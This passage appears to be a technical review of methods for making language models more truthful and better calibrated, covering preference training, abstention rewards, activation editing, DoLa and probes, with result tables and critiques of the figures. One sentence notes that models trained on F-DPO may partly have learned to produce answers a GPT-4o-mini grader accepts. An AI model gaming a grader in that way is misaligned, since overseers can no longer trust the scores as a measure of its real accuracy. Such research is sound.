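The log loss produced the highest accuracy and the best calibration, so a model can improve on both at once. Accuracy also depended on the choice of example responses. For math and trivia, the model trained on its own correct responses. When it trained on the original solutions from GSM8K instead, accuracy on that set fell from 92.5% to 83.1%.

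Better calibration also made the model's confidence easier to use. Xie and colleagues had the model look up supporting text whenever its confidence in a TriviaQA answer fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 2% to 84% for the model trained with the log loss. For the starting model, the share rose only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1.

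### Preference training for factual accuracy

DPO can also reward truth if the preferred response in each pair is the more factual one. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had models write several biographies of the same person and several answers to the same medical question. They split each response into claims, scored the claims, and marked the response with the higher average score in each pair as preferred. One version checked the claims against Wikipedia. The other turned each claim into a question, asked Llama 1 7B the question 20 times, and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the claim's score.

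For biographies by Llama 2 7B, the results per response were:

| | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| DPO with Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| DPO with confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

The confidence version assumes that the model supplying the scores is well calibrated. Tian and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model is also well calibrated. It may not be, because the training teaches a model to leave out claims on which its answers vary, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones it repeats every time. Its confidence might then be less useful for finding errors, even though it makes fewer.

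Training a model on more accurate text can even make it less truthful. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B access to retrieved documents, which raised the share of correct facts in its biographies from 39% to 55%. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer these biographies over those it wrote without the documents. When the trained model wrote without documents, its share of correct facts fell from 39% to 24%, and errors per biography rose from 22 to 35. When both the preferred and rejected biographies came from the model's own output without documents, the share rose slightly, from 39% to 42%.

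Their explanation is that the better biographies contained facts the model didn't know, so the training encouraged it to state unfamiliar things. A model that learns to write specific dates and places whether or not it knows them has learned to ignore its own uncertainty, which affects its honesty as well as its truthfulness.

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested a method called F-DPO on seven models. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each response in ordinary preference data as factual or not, and swapped the preferred and rejected responses when only the rejected one was factual. They also changed the DPO loss to push factual and non-factual responses further apart.

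Ordinary DPO raised the rate of false responses in five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it in six, for example from 42% to 8% in Qwen3 8B, but raised it from 10% to 12% in Gemma 2 2B. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 14B chose the true answer 50% of the time before training, 47% after ordinary DPO and 59% after F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main test, so models may partly have learned to produce answers that this grader accepts, but TruthfulQA has its own answer key.

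F-DPO's change to the loss could plausibly harm calibration. DPO measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. F-DPO subtracts 100 from that measure when only the preferred response is true, so training keeps strongly increasing the ratio of the two probabilities until it has grown by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰. This is less extreme than it looks when spread over several hundred tokens, but it still pushes the model strongly toward certainty.

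Like Lin and colleagues, Chaduvula and colleagues judged their models by factuality and helpfulness. Tian and colleagues counted correct and incorrect facts. These measurements show that factuality training can make models more truthful, but not whether it preserves calibration, because that requires comparing the trained models' confidence with their accuracy.

### Training a model to abstain

A model can also reduce its errors by declining to answer. As shown earlier, deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the most direct version of this idea in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They chose a random threshold t for each math problem, stated the threshold and the penalty in the prompt, and rewarded the model accordingly.

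The training didn't work. The model abstained about as often at every threshold, even at zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues think that changing the threshold from problem to problem made the reward too noisy to learn from.

They then had the model state a confidence q with every answer and averaged the reward over all thresholds. To keep the rewards bounded, they gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. This preserves the break-even point, because an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds 2t − 1 when p exceeds t. A model with confidence q answers at every threshold below q and abstains at the rest. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, the abstentions contribute q − q². The total is therefore

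- q + q − q² = 2q − q² for a right answer
- −q + q − q² = −q² for a wrong answer

These equal the RLCR rewards, 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and 0 − q² for a wrong one. An answer given with 70% confidence scores 0.91 if right and −0.49 if wrong.

Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which leads to the log score. They avoided the failure described above by capping confidence at both ends and making the reward for right answers large enough. With caps of 1% and 99%, for example, the reward for a right answer is 4.6 times as large, relative to the log penalty, as in the version that fails.

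The researchers trained the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B on math problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems. They measured calibration with a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that smooths over neighboring confidence levels instead of using bins.

| | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.715 |
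| Correctness reward only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.786 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.902 |
| Capped log reward | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.179 | 0.854 |
| Critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.141 | 0.881 |

The methods differ widely in calibration, but their accuracies are too close to rank on 100 problems. The Brier-based reward cut calibration error by more than two thirds compared with the correctness reward, with no sign of lower accuracy.

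The correctness reward also improved AUROC here and on two other sets of competition problems. Damani and colleagues had found that the same kind of reward left stated confidence no better than chance. One difference is that Wu and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model whose stated confidence was already fairly informative, while Damani and colleagues started from a base model whose confidence was close to useless. RLVR may preserve a useful confidence signal that already exists but fail to create one.

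The critic in the last row is a second network that PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used here, trains to predict the reward. Because the reward is for correctness and the critic minimizes squared error, its prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right. This estimate was the best-calibrated signal on this test, so developers who use PPO already have a good estimate of correctness on their training subject, even when the model's stated confidence is far too high.

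### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

Wu and colleagues tested their math-trained models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Training with the Brier-based reward lowered the starting model's calibration error from 0.821 to 0.459 and raised its AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704. The critic's calibration error was 0.665, worse than the Brier-trained model's.

Wu and colleagues note that the model's calibration error of 0.459 is similar to that of some much larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.451. But the smaller model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so its error implies an average confidence of around 50%. If it had stated 0% on every question, its calibration error would have been 0.058. Some ability to recognize doubtful answers had transferred from mathematics, but the model was still badly overconfident.

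*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) provides an independent check of the earlier results. Lee and Lee ran RLVR and RLCR on three models, training on Big-Math and testing on six sets of math problems and six sets from other subjects.

| Model | Version | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 41.2% | 0.54 | 43.5% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
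| | RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | Base | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| | RLVR | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Base | 33.2% | 0.63 | 46.0% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| | RLVR | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |

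All three models showed the same pattern that Damani and colleagues found. RLVR lowered ECE on math and raised it on other subjects, though only slightly for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, ECE on other subjects rose by 0.14 while accuracy fell by only 4 points, so most of the increase came from higher confidence. For Llama, lower accuracy explains more than half of the increase.

RLCR lowered ECE in every case, but its effect on accuracy was less predictable than the original experiments suggested. Math accuracy was lower than with RLVR by 0.6 points for Qwen3, 2 points for Qwen2.5 and 7.4 points for Llama. Llama began with the lowest math accuracy, so its larger drop might be partly due to the weak incentive that RLCR gives on hard questions.

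On other subjects, RLCR raised AUROC over the starting model by only 0.01 to 0.03. It made the models less confident overall but not much better at recognizing their errors. Damani and colleagues saw larger gains, from 0.54 to 0.68 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.53 to 0.60 after training on math. Their HotpotQA questions often lacked the necessary paragraphs, so the model practiced noticing when it didn't have enough information. That skill may transfer better than doubt about a calculation.

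Lee and Lee propose a further change, in which the model states one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. The model loses points for any difference between the two when the answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong. This lowered ECE on other subjects to between 0.16 and 0.19, and accuracy was 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than RLCR's.

However, the modified reward is no longer proper. If both new penalties have the same weight as the Brier penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. Some of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from a bias toward low confidence that offsets the models' overconfidence on unfamiliar subjects. Such a shift doesn't affect AUROC, which rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3 but was no higher than with RLCR for the other two models.

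### Confidence in the separate claims of a long answer

A single confidence score isn't much use for a biography with 20 facts, some certain and some doubtful. The model needs to state a confidence for each claim, which raises the problem of how to train it to do that.

Wu and colleagues had labels only for the final answers to math problems, so they combined the confidences of all the steps in a solution into one and applied the Brier-based reward to that. When the confidences are multiplied, ten steps at 80% each give 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution, but each step still looks fairly safe. When the lowest confidence is used instead, the model has to mark at least one step as doubtful to make the combined confidence low. On BeyondAIME, with GPT-5 judging the individual steps, the AUROC of step-level confidence was 0.62 for the starting model, 0.74 after training with the product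 and 0.79 after training with the minimum.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, checked every claim against retrieved evidence so they could reward each one separately. They first tried a joint reward like RLCR's on Llama 3.1 8B, summing correctness and the Brier term over all claims in a response. About 95% of the resulting confidences were above 0.9.

They give two reasons for this. First, as training made more of the claims true, high confidence became a good choice for nearly all of them. Second, GRPO compares whole responses that contain different claims, so differences in how many claims are true far outweigh differences in how well the stated confidence fits the claims. Fine-tuning methods such as ConfTuner, which applies the Brier score to every percentage the model could have written, give a more direct signal about confidence.

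The joint reward may also have encouraged padding answers with extra claims. Each claim earned 1 point if it was correct, plus 1 minus the squared error of its confidence, minus a fixed penalty. With the penalty of 0.6 used in the main experiments, a claim with calibrated confidence p earns p² + 0.4 on average, so even a claim that is certainly false earns 0.4 points if it is stated with 0% confidence.

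Liu and Wang therefore trained confidence and accuracy in separate stages. They had another model correct the confidences in a response while leaving its claims alone, and used DPO to teach the model to prefer the corrected version. Then they rewarded true claims with GRPO but excluded the confidence numbers from that update. On FactBench, a set of open-ended factual requests, the results were:

| | Share of claims correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
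| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before either stage | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
| Confidence stage only | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Both stages | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

The separate stages mainly improved AUROC. The confidence stage slightly worsened ECE and the Brier score, and the final Brier score was no better than the joint method's. Stating 84% for every claim would have given a Brier score of 0.132, much better than any version in the table. The trained confidences help rank claims, so a developer can use them to filter out doubtful ones, but they aren't well calibrated.

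The conflict between accuracy and calibration is clearer on biographies. The full method raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang say that the original model looks well calibrated mainly because it is often wrong and has low confidence throughout. But its Brier score of 0.239 was slightly better than the 0.248 it would have got by stating its average accuracy every time. The trained model scored 0.268, worse than the 0.225 it would have got the same way. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers took the original model's confidence from token probabilities and the trained model's from the numbers it wrote.

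## Experiments that edit activations toward truth

Activation editing changes a model's activations while it answers and leaves its weights alone, unlike preference training and rewards for correct answers. The idea comes from evidence that models sometimes hold information they don't use. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes on LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to judge whether an answer was true. The best probes were right about 40 percentage points more often than the model's own written answers. That gap overstates the probes' advantage, because guessing gets about half of such judgments right. Still, the result suggested that pushing the activations in the right direction might make the answers more truthful.

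### The TruthfulQA questions

Many of these methods use TruthfulQA for training, testing or both. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition. They tested the first batch on GPT-3 and dropped the questions it reliably got right, leaving 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human tester. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, probably because they had learned popular falsehoods more thoroughly.

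Declining to answer counts as truthful, as in the earlier definition, so a model that always says "I have no comment" would score 100%. To catch this, graders also mark whether each answer is informative. The GPT-3 model that was truthful 58% of the time gave answers that were both truthful and informative only 21% of the time. There is also a multiple-choice version. In the form Li and colleagues used, the model gets a question right if it assigns a true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones.

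### How inference-time intervention works

The method of Li and colleagues, usually shortened to ITI, edits attention heads. These are small components, many in each layer, that collect information from earlier tokens and add it to a running vector that the layers pass along. ITI has four steps:

1. Pair each TruthfulQA question with its true and false reference answers (5,918 pairs in all), run each pair through the model, and record every head's output at the last token.
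2. Train a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and rank the heads by how well their probes do on pairs held out from training. The best head reached 83.3%, while many were no better than chance. Keep the top 48.
3. For each of these heads, find the direction θ that leads from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones. Also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction.
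4. While the model writes its answer, add ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every token, where α sets the strength of the edit.

If x is the running vector, a is a head's normal output and Q is the matrix that converts that output back to the size of x, the edited attention step is

new x = x + sum over heads of Q(a + ασθ)

with θ set to zero for the heads that ITI leaves alone. Li and colleagues chose α = 15 after trying a range of values, so the edit moves each chosen head by 15 standard deviations, far outside its usual range. The added vector is the same for every question. Developers can even store it permanently in the model's bias terms. It therefore carries no information about whether the model knows the answer to a particular question, and any difference between questions has to come from how the rest of the network responds.

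Li and colleagues tested ITI on Alpaca and Vicuna, two early instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 7B.

| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Multiple choice | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% | 2.63 | 0 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% | 3.36 | 1.41 |

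ITI doubled Alpaca's rate of truthful answers. Empty answers explain little of this gain, because the combined score rose almost as much. They explain more of Vicuna's gain, where truthfulness rose by 33 points and the combined score by 22.5. Li and colleagues found that the number of "I have no comment" answers depends on α, and they advise users to raise α if they care more about avoiding falsehoods than getting helpful answers.

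Multiple-choice accuracy rose by only 4 to 6 points. A model can make its written answers truthful by being more guarded, but it can't do this when ranking fixed answers. The multiple-choice test also measures token probabilities more directly, so the edit may have improved those less than the written answers suggest. On other question sets, the same edit raised the accuracy of LLaMA 7B from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU and from 89.6% to 91.1% on a version of TriviaQA that pairs the true answer with one plausible false one.

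### Why the side-effect checks don't measure calibration

The last two columns of the table show the study's checks for side effects, both measured on ordinary web text. Cross-entropy is the average log score for predicting the next token, and KL divergence compares the edited model's predictions with the original's.

Cross-entropy is based on a proper scoring rule, but it scores predictions of the next words of web pages, whereas calibration here means how well the model's confidence matches whether its answers are right. An edit could make every answer overconfident while barely changing the predictions of web text. In these experiments, the edits also made those predictions worse. Cross-entropy rose by 0.36 for Alpaca, which means the probability assigned to the actual next token fell by about 30% (as a geometric mean), and for Vicuna it fell by about half.

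KL divergence has a different problem because it uses the original model as the standard. An overconfident model has a divergence of zero if left unedited, and correcting its overconfidence with temperature scaling would raise the divergence. A very small divergence would be reassuring if the original model was well calibrated. But the values here are several times 1/8, the point at which the bound by Wang and colleagues discussed earlier stops being informative.

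This gap is common in the field. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, listed the side-effect checks in twelve papers on steering, another name for activation editing. Eight checked fluency or performance on standard benchmarks, and two checked a property closely related to the one they were trying to change. The only check listed for ITI is on coherence.

### What a uniform shift would do to confidence

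Suppose an edit adds a fixed vector just before the output layer. Ignoring normalization, this adds a fixed amount to the difference between two tokens' scores, which multiplies the odds between them by a constant. The idealized example below shows how this could make a model more truthful but less calibrated.

Each question has two possible answers, and the edit favors the one that resembles the true answers in its training data. On every question, that answer has a 60% chance of being true. For some questions, a popular misconception has pulled the model's probability for it down to 0.30. For the others, the model already gives it the correct 0.60. The edit multiplies the odds by 3.5:

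- 0.30 is odds of 0.43, which become 1.5, or a probability of 0.60.
- 0.60 is odds of 1.5, which become 5.25, or a probability of 0.84.

The edit fully corrects the misconceptions but makes the model overconfident on everything else, so its overall effect depends on the mix of questions. In this table, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's more probable answer is right, and expected calibration error (ECE) uses the probability of that answer.

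| Share of questions with a misconception | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 40% → 60% | 0.30 → 0 |
| 50% | 50% → 60% | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| 10% | 58% → 60% | 0.03 → 0.22 |

A developer who tested this edit on a set like TruthfulQA would see accuracy and calibration improve together. On everyday questions, accuracy would rise slightly but calibration would get much worse. Calibration would break even on a test where about 44% of the questions involve a misconception. The harm is reversible in this example, because a correction fitted afterward could map 84% confidence back to 60% without changing any answers.

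Real edits needn't act so uniformly. ITI changes heads in many layers, and every later layer processes the result. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, criticize methods that tune each layer's edit separately, because this doesn't account for the edit's effect on later layers and causes unintended shifts on new inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of constructing a steering vector. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. An uneven edit could be better for calibration than a uniform one if it acts mainly where the model is wrong, but it could also be worse, since no single correction would undo it.

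### A direct comparison with doubtful numbers

The most direct measurements of ITI's effect on calibration come from Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, who ran it as a baseline for their own method. They used three instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters each and seven sets of multiple-choice questions. These are their results for Mistral 7B, before and after ITI:

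| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 61.4% → 61.5% | 0.032 → 0.120 | 0.197 → 0.178 | 0.58 → 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 61.9% → 61.9% | 0.086 → 0.260 | 0.218 → 0.223 | 0.63 → 0.72 |
| Math-MC (math) | 44.9% → 27.6% | 0.202 → 0.759 | 0.294 → 0.516 | 0.92 → 1.57 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% → 66.7% | 0.150 → 0.163 | 0.184 → 0.217 | 0.63 → 0.68 |
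| MMLU | 61.3% → 59.0% | 0.185 → 0.177 | 0.226 → 0.226 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 50.4% → 50.2% | 0.114 → 0.114 | 0.245 → 0.225 | 0.70 → 0.61 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 81.2% → 74.4% | 0.329 → 0.122 | 0.243 → 0.218 | 0.68 → 0.63 |

If these figures are right, ITI often seriously damaged calibration without making the model more accurate. On ARC-Challenge, ECE tripled while accuracy did not change.

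The improvement on HellaSwag would fit the uniform-shift example. At 81% accuracy, overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above 0.19, so the unedited model must have been underconfident on many questions. A general increase in confidence would therefore have helped. Accuracy also fell by 7 points, which brought it closer to the model's low confidence.

On RACE, the Brier score improved even though ECE and the log score got worse. Accuracy hardly changed, so the uncertainty term stayed at about 0.237. If the Brier score covers only the chosen option, as its size suggests, it could have improved only if resolution rose from about 0.04 to at least 0.07. The edited model would then have been better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its confidence would have matched its accuracy less closely. A few very confident errors could explain why the log score got worse.

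Miao and colleagues edited only the last token, whereas the original method of Li and colleagues edited every token of the answer. Their formula also leaves out σ, so their strengths of 0.5 to 3 aren't comparable with the original strength of 15. They chose the number of heads from 24, 48 and 96, tried two kinds of direction, and picked the strength that gave the lowest ECE on validation questions. Picking the strength this way should have favored calibration, so the large increases in ECE are surprising.

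The numbers themselves have a bigger problem. Here is the ECE before and after ITI for all three models on the four datasets that Miao and colleagues used to test transfer:

| | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek 7B | After ÷ before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0858 → 0.2601 | 0.0484 → 0.1467 | 0.0620 → 0.1880 | 3.03 for all three |
| HellaSwag | 0.3288 → 0.1218 | 0.2851 → 0.1056 | 0.2948 → 0.1092 | 0.370 for all three |
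| OpenBookQA | 0.1140 → 0.1140 | 0.1764 → 0.1764 | 0.1712 → 0.1712 | 1 for all three |
| Math-MC | 0.2016 → 0.7594 | 0.0512 → 0.1929 | 0.1311 → 0.4939 | 3.77 for all three |

Three different models would not respond to an edit in the same proportion to three significant figures. The pattern extends to other columns, such as Math-MC, where ITI left each model with 61.4% of its original accuracy. On OpenBookQA, ECE is identical with and without ITI, although the Brier and log scores differ.

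At least one pair of figures is also mathematically impossible. The Brier score can't be lower than the square of ECE, because the average of squared gaps is never less than the square of the average gap. For Mistral on Math-MC, an ECE of 0.759 requires a Brier score above 0.57, but the paper gives 0.516. Summing over all the options, as the paper's definition does, could only raise the score. There is another discrepancy in the conference slides by Miao and colleagues, which list Mistral's baseline accuracy on Math-MC as 27.4% rather than 44.9%.

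The most likely explanation is that some or all of the ITI rows came from rescaling the baseline's results. Whatever the cause, the three models can't count as three independent tests, and even the figures for Mistral may not be measurements. The comparison is weak evidence that ITI harms calibration, and the question needs a new experiment.

### Correcting the probabilities instead

CORAL, the method that Miao and colleagues were proposing, works quite differently from ITI. It reads the model's activations but doesn't change them. For each option j on a multiple-choice question, it trains a probe to predict the error in the model's probability p:

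error = 1 − p if the option is right, and −p if it is wrong

The probe minimizes squared error, so its ideal prediction is the option's real chance of being right, given the activations, minus p. Adding this prediction to p would give a calibrated probability. In practice, CORAL first subtracts the average prediction across the options, so that the corrections sum to zero, and multiplies them by an adjustable strength. It then adds them to the original probabilities, sets any negative results to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to one. For example, if the options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the corrections are −0.25, +0.15, +0.05 and +0.05, the new probabilities are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Larger corrections would change the preferred option, which is how the method can also improve accuracy.

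For Mistral on MMLU, CORAL raised accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2% and cut ECE from 0.185 to 0.033. Without retraining, it raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 61.9% to 73.5% and cut ECE from 0.086 to 0.037. These rows don't show the constant ratios of the ITI rows, but they come from the same tables, so they deserve some caution. Scoring-rule theory would predict the direction of these changes, because CORAL's training target is the Brier score. The results provide little evidence about whether activation edits preserve calibration, since CORAL edits only the output. The method also needs a fixed list of options to score.

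Miao and colleagues trained a probe on each of DeepSeek's 960 attention heads to predict the same errors. The best head explained only 8.5% of the variance in those errors, and capturing 80% of the total signal took 526 heads. The top 48 heads, the number that ITI edits, held about 16%. So a small group of heads may be enough to shift a model toward true-sounding answers while containing little of the information needed to set the model's confidence correctly.

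Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, also started with calibration. They estimated confidence from activations, which lowered average ECE by up to 39% compared with other methods, and then used these estimates to guide the model toward answers it was more confident in. This made several models more factual on TruthfulQA and other difficult datasets. Because the method uses calibrated confidence to guide answers, making a model more truthful doesn't have to damage its calibration.

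### Choosing the strength of the edit for each question

A fixed edit strength is unlikely to suit every question. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat answered some questions correctly only under a weak edit, others only under a strong one, and some at no strength. Their method, LITO, therefore uses ITI to generate five answers at strengths from 5 to 25. A small recurrent network takes the model's final-layer activations for all five and predicts which answers are accurate. LITO then returns the answer with the highest token probability among those predicted to be accurate, or "I have no comment" if there are none.

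The researchers scored LITO by the geometric mean of accuracy and truthfulness, where truthfulness is the share of questions that the model either answers correctly or declines. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right scores 30. If it instead answers 27% of the questions correctly and declines 53%, its truthfulness is 80% and its score is about 46. The score thus rewards a model for declining questions it would probably get wrong, even if it also loses some right answers.

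For Llama 2 7B Chat on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the score was 29.2 without editing, 31.7 with the best single strength and 38.8 with LITO. Most of the gain came from choosing among the answers and declining questions. A simpler rule, which took the answer with the highest token probability and declined if that probability was below 0.6, scored 33.5. With Vicuna on TriviaQA, the simpler rule scored 72.5 and LITO 72.0. Token probabilities after editing evidently still carried some information about which answers were right. With the much smaller GPT-2 Large on science questions, the simpler rule scored only 27.8, compared with 39.4 without editing. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggest that small models may be poorly calibrated.

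But they didn't compare confidence with accuracy. LITO picks the answer with the highest of up to five probabilities, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so its confidence in the chosen answers may well be inflated. The theory of abstention also showed that declining questions at a fixed threshold doesn't require calibration.

### Contrasting layers during decoding

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", changes neither the weights nor the activations. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, observed that when a model has to produce a name or a date, its prediction often keeps changing in the last layers, as if factual knowledge enters late. Their method converts an earlier layer's activations into token probabilities too, choosing the layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. Then it sets

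new probability of a token ∝ final probability / probability at the earlier layer

DoLa excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final-layer probability, so that it doesn't promote nonsense. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. It gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 at both the earlier and final layers, while Olympia rises from 0.05 to 0.45. The ratios of final to earlier probability are 1 for Seattle and 9 for Olympia, so DoLa gives Seattle 10% and Olympia 90%.

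The answer is now right, but the 90% measures how much Olympia's probability grew between layers, not how likely Olympia is to be correct. The formula can also make a probability too low. If one token has a probability of 90% at both layers and another has 10% at both, DoLa gives them 50% each. Even if the original probabilities were perfectly calibrated, nothing in the method ties the new ones to accuracy.

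On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised LLaMA 7B's rate of truthful answers from 30.4% to 42.1%. It lowered the 33-billion-parameter version's rate from 62.5% to 56.4%, but raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%, because the model declined 8.2% of the questions instead of 38.1%. The larger model therefore gave more useful true answers but also more false ones, so a user who worries mainly about being misled would have preferred the original.

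In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested how DoLa affects confidence. On TriviaQA, it made three chat models look much surer, cutting the average entropy of their token probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, by 41% to 62%. But in all three, confidence became slightly worse at identifying poor answers. For Llama 2 7B Chat, discarding the least confident answers first achieved 61.2% of the quality improvement from a perfect ordering, down from 63.0% without DoLa. The paper doesn't report ECE for this test, but if the models were already overconfident, sharper probabilities would have worsened their calibration unless accuracy rose as much as confidence.

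The gains in accuracy may not hold across models either. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa and two other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models didn't improve, and some got worse.

### Steering toward confidence or honesty

Some methods push the model directly toward confidence. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents USteer, which needs no labeled answers. At each step, USteer finds the token that a late layer favors and shifts the activations to align more closely with it. The method aims to improve accuracy by raising confidence, since confident predictions are more often right. For Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 54.1% on CommonsenseQA and from 34.2% to 36.2% on GSM8K. ITI did about as well, with 54.5% and 35.6%.

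Liu and colleagues judged the methods by accuracy and speed. Calibration should be tested separately, because USteer raises the signal that a developer might use to detect errors. If the favored token is wrong, the edit strengthens the mistake and makes it harder to notice. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a suitable vector can also raise or lower stated confidence almost linearly.

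Other recent work steers toward honesty and usually tests it with the MASK benchmark. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) spreads the edit over many layers, with the strongest push in the middle of that range. This beat no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports larger effects for Llama 3.3 70B. Adding the same vector to every token raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to 77.1%. Two methods that edit only tokens whose activations look dishonest raised it to 75.5% and 81.2%.

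These edits seem to do what their designers intended, but MASK doesn't measure calibration. It compares the answer a model gives under pressure with the model's own belief, so a model can score as perfectly honest while its beliefs stay as inaccurate as before. The comparison also ignores degrees of belief. A model that asserts a claim without hedging counts as honest whether it is 60% or 99% sure.

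## Whether the model still represents its own uncertainty

A model that states 95% confidence in every answer may have lost the information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, or its activations may still contain that information and only the stated number may be wrong. If the information is still there, developers only have to extract it rather than train the ability again.

An earlier result suggests that part of the problem is how the model reports its uncertainty. After Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), but its token probabilities still did better (AUROC 0.72). Probes can test more directly whether a model still represents its uncertainty.

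Xi and colleagues compared a probe with stated confidence in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B. They trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict correctness from the activations just before the final answer, then tested it on other datasets. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and works, Qwen's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.812, while the probe had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.913. The probe did better than stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and Brier score for both models on each of four datasets.

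The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking a majority vote. Detecting which questions the model can answer is enough for good calibration, but it doesn't reliably identify the right answer among several candidates.

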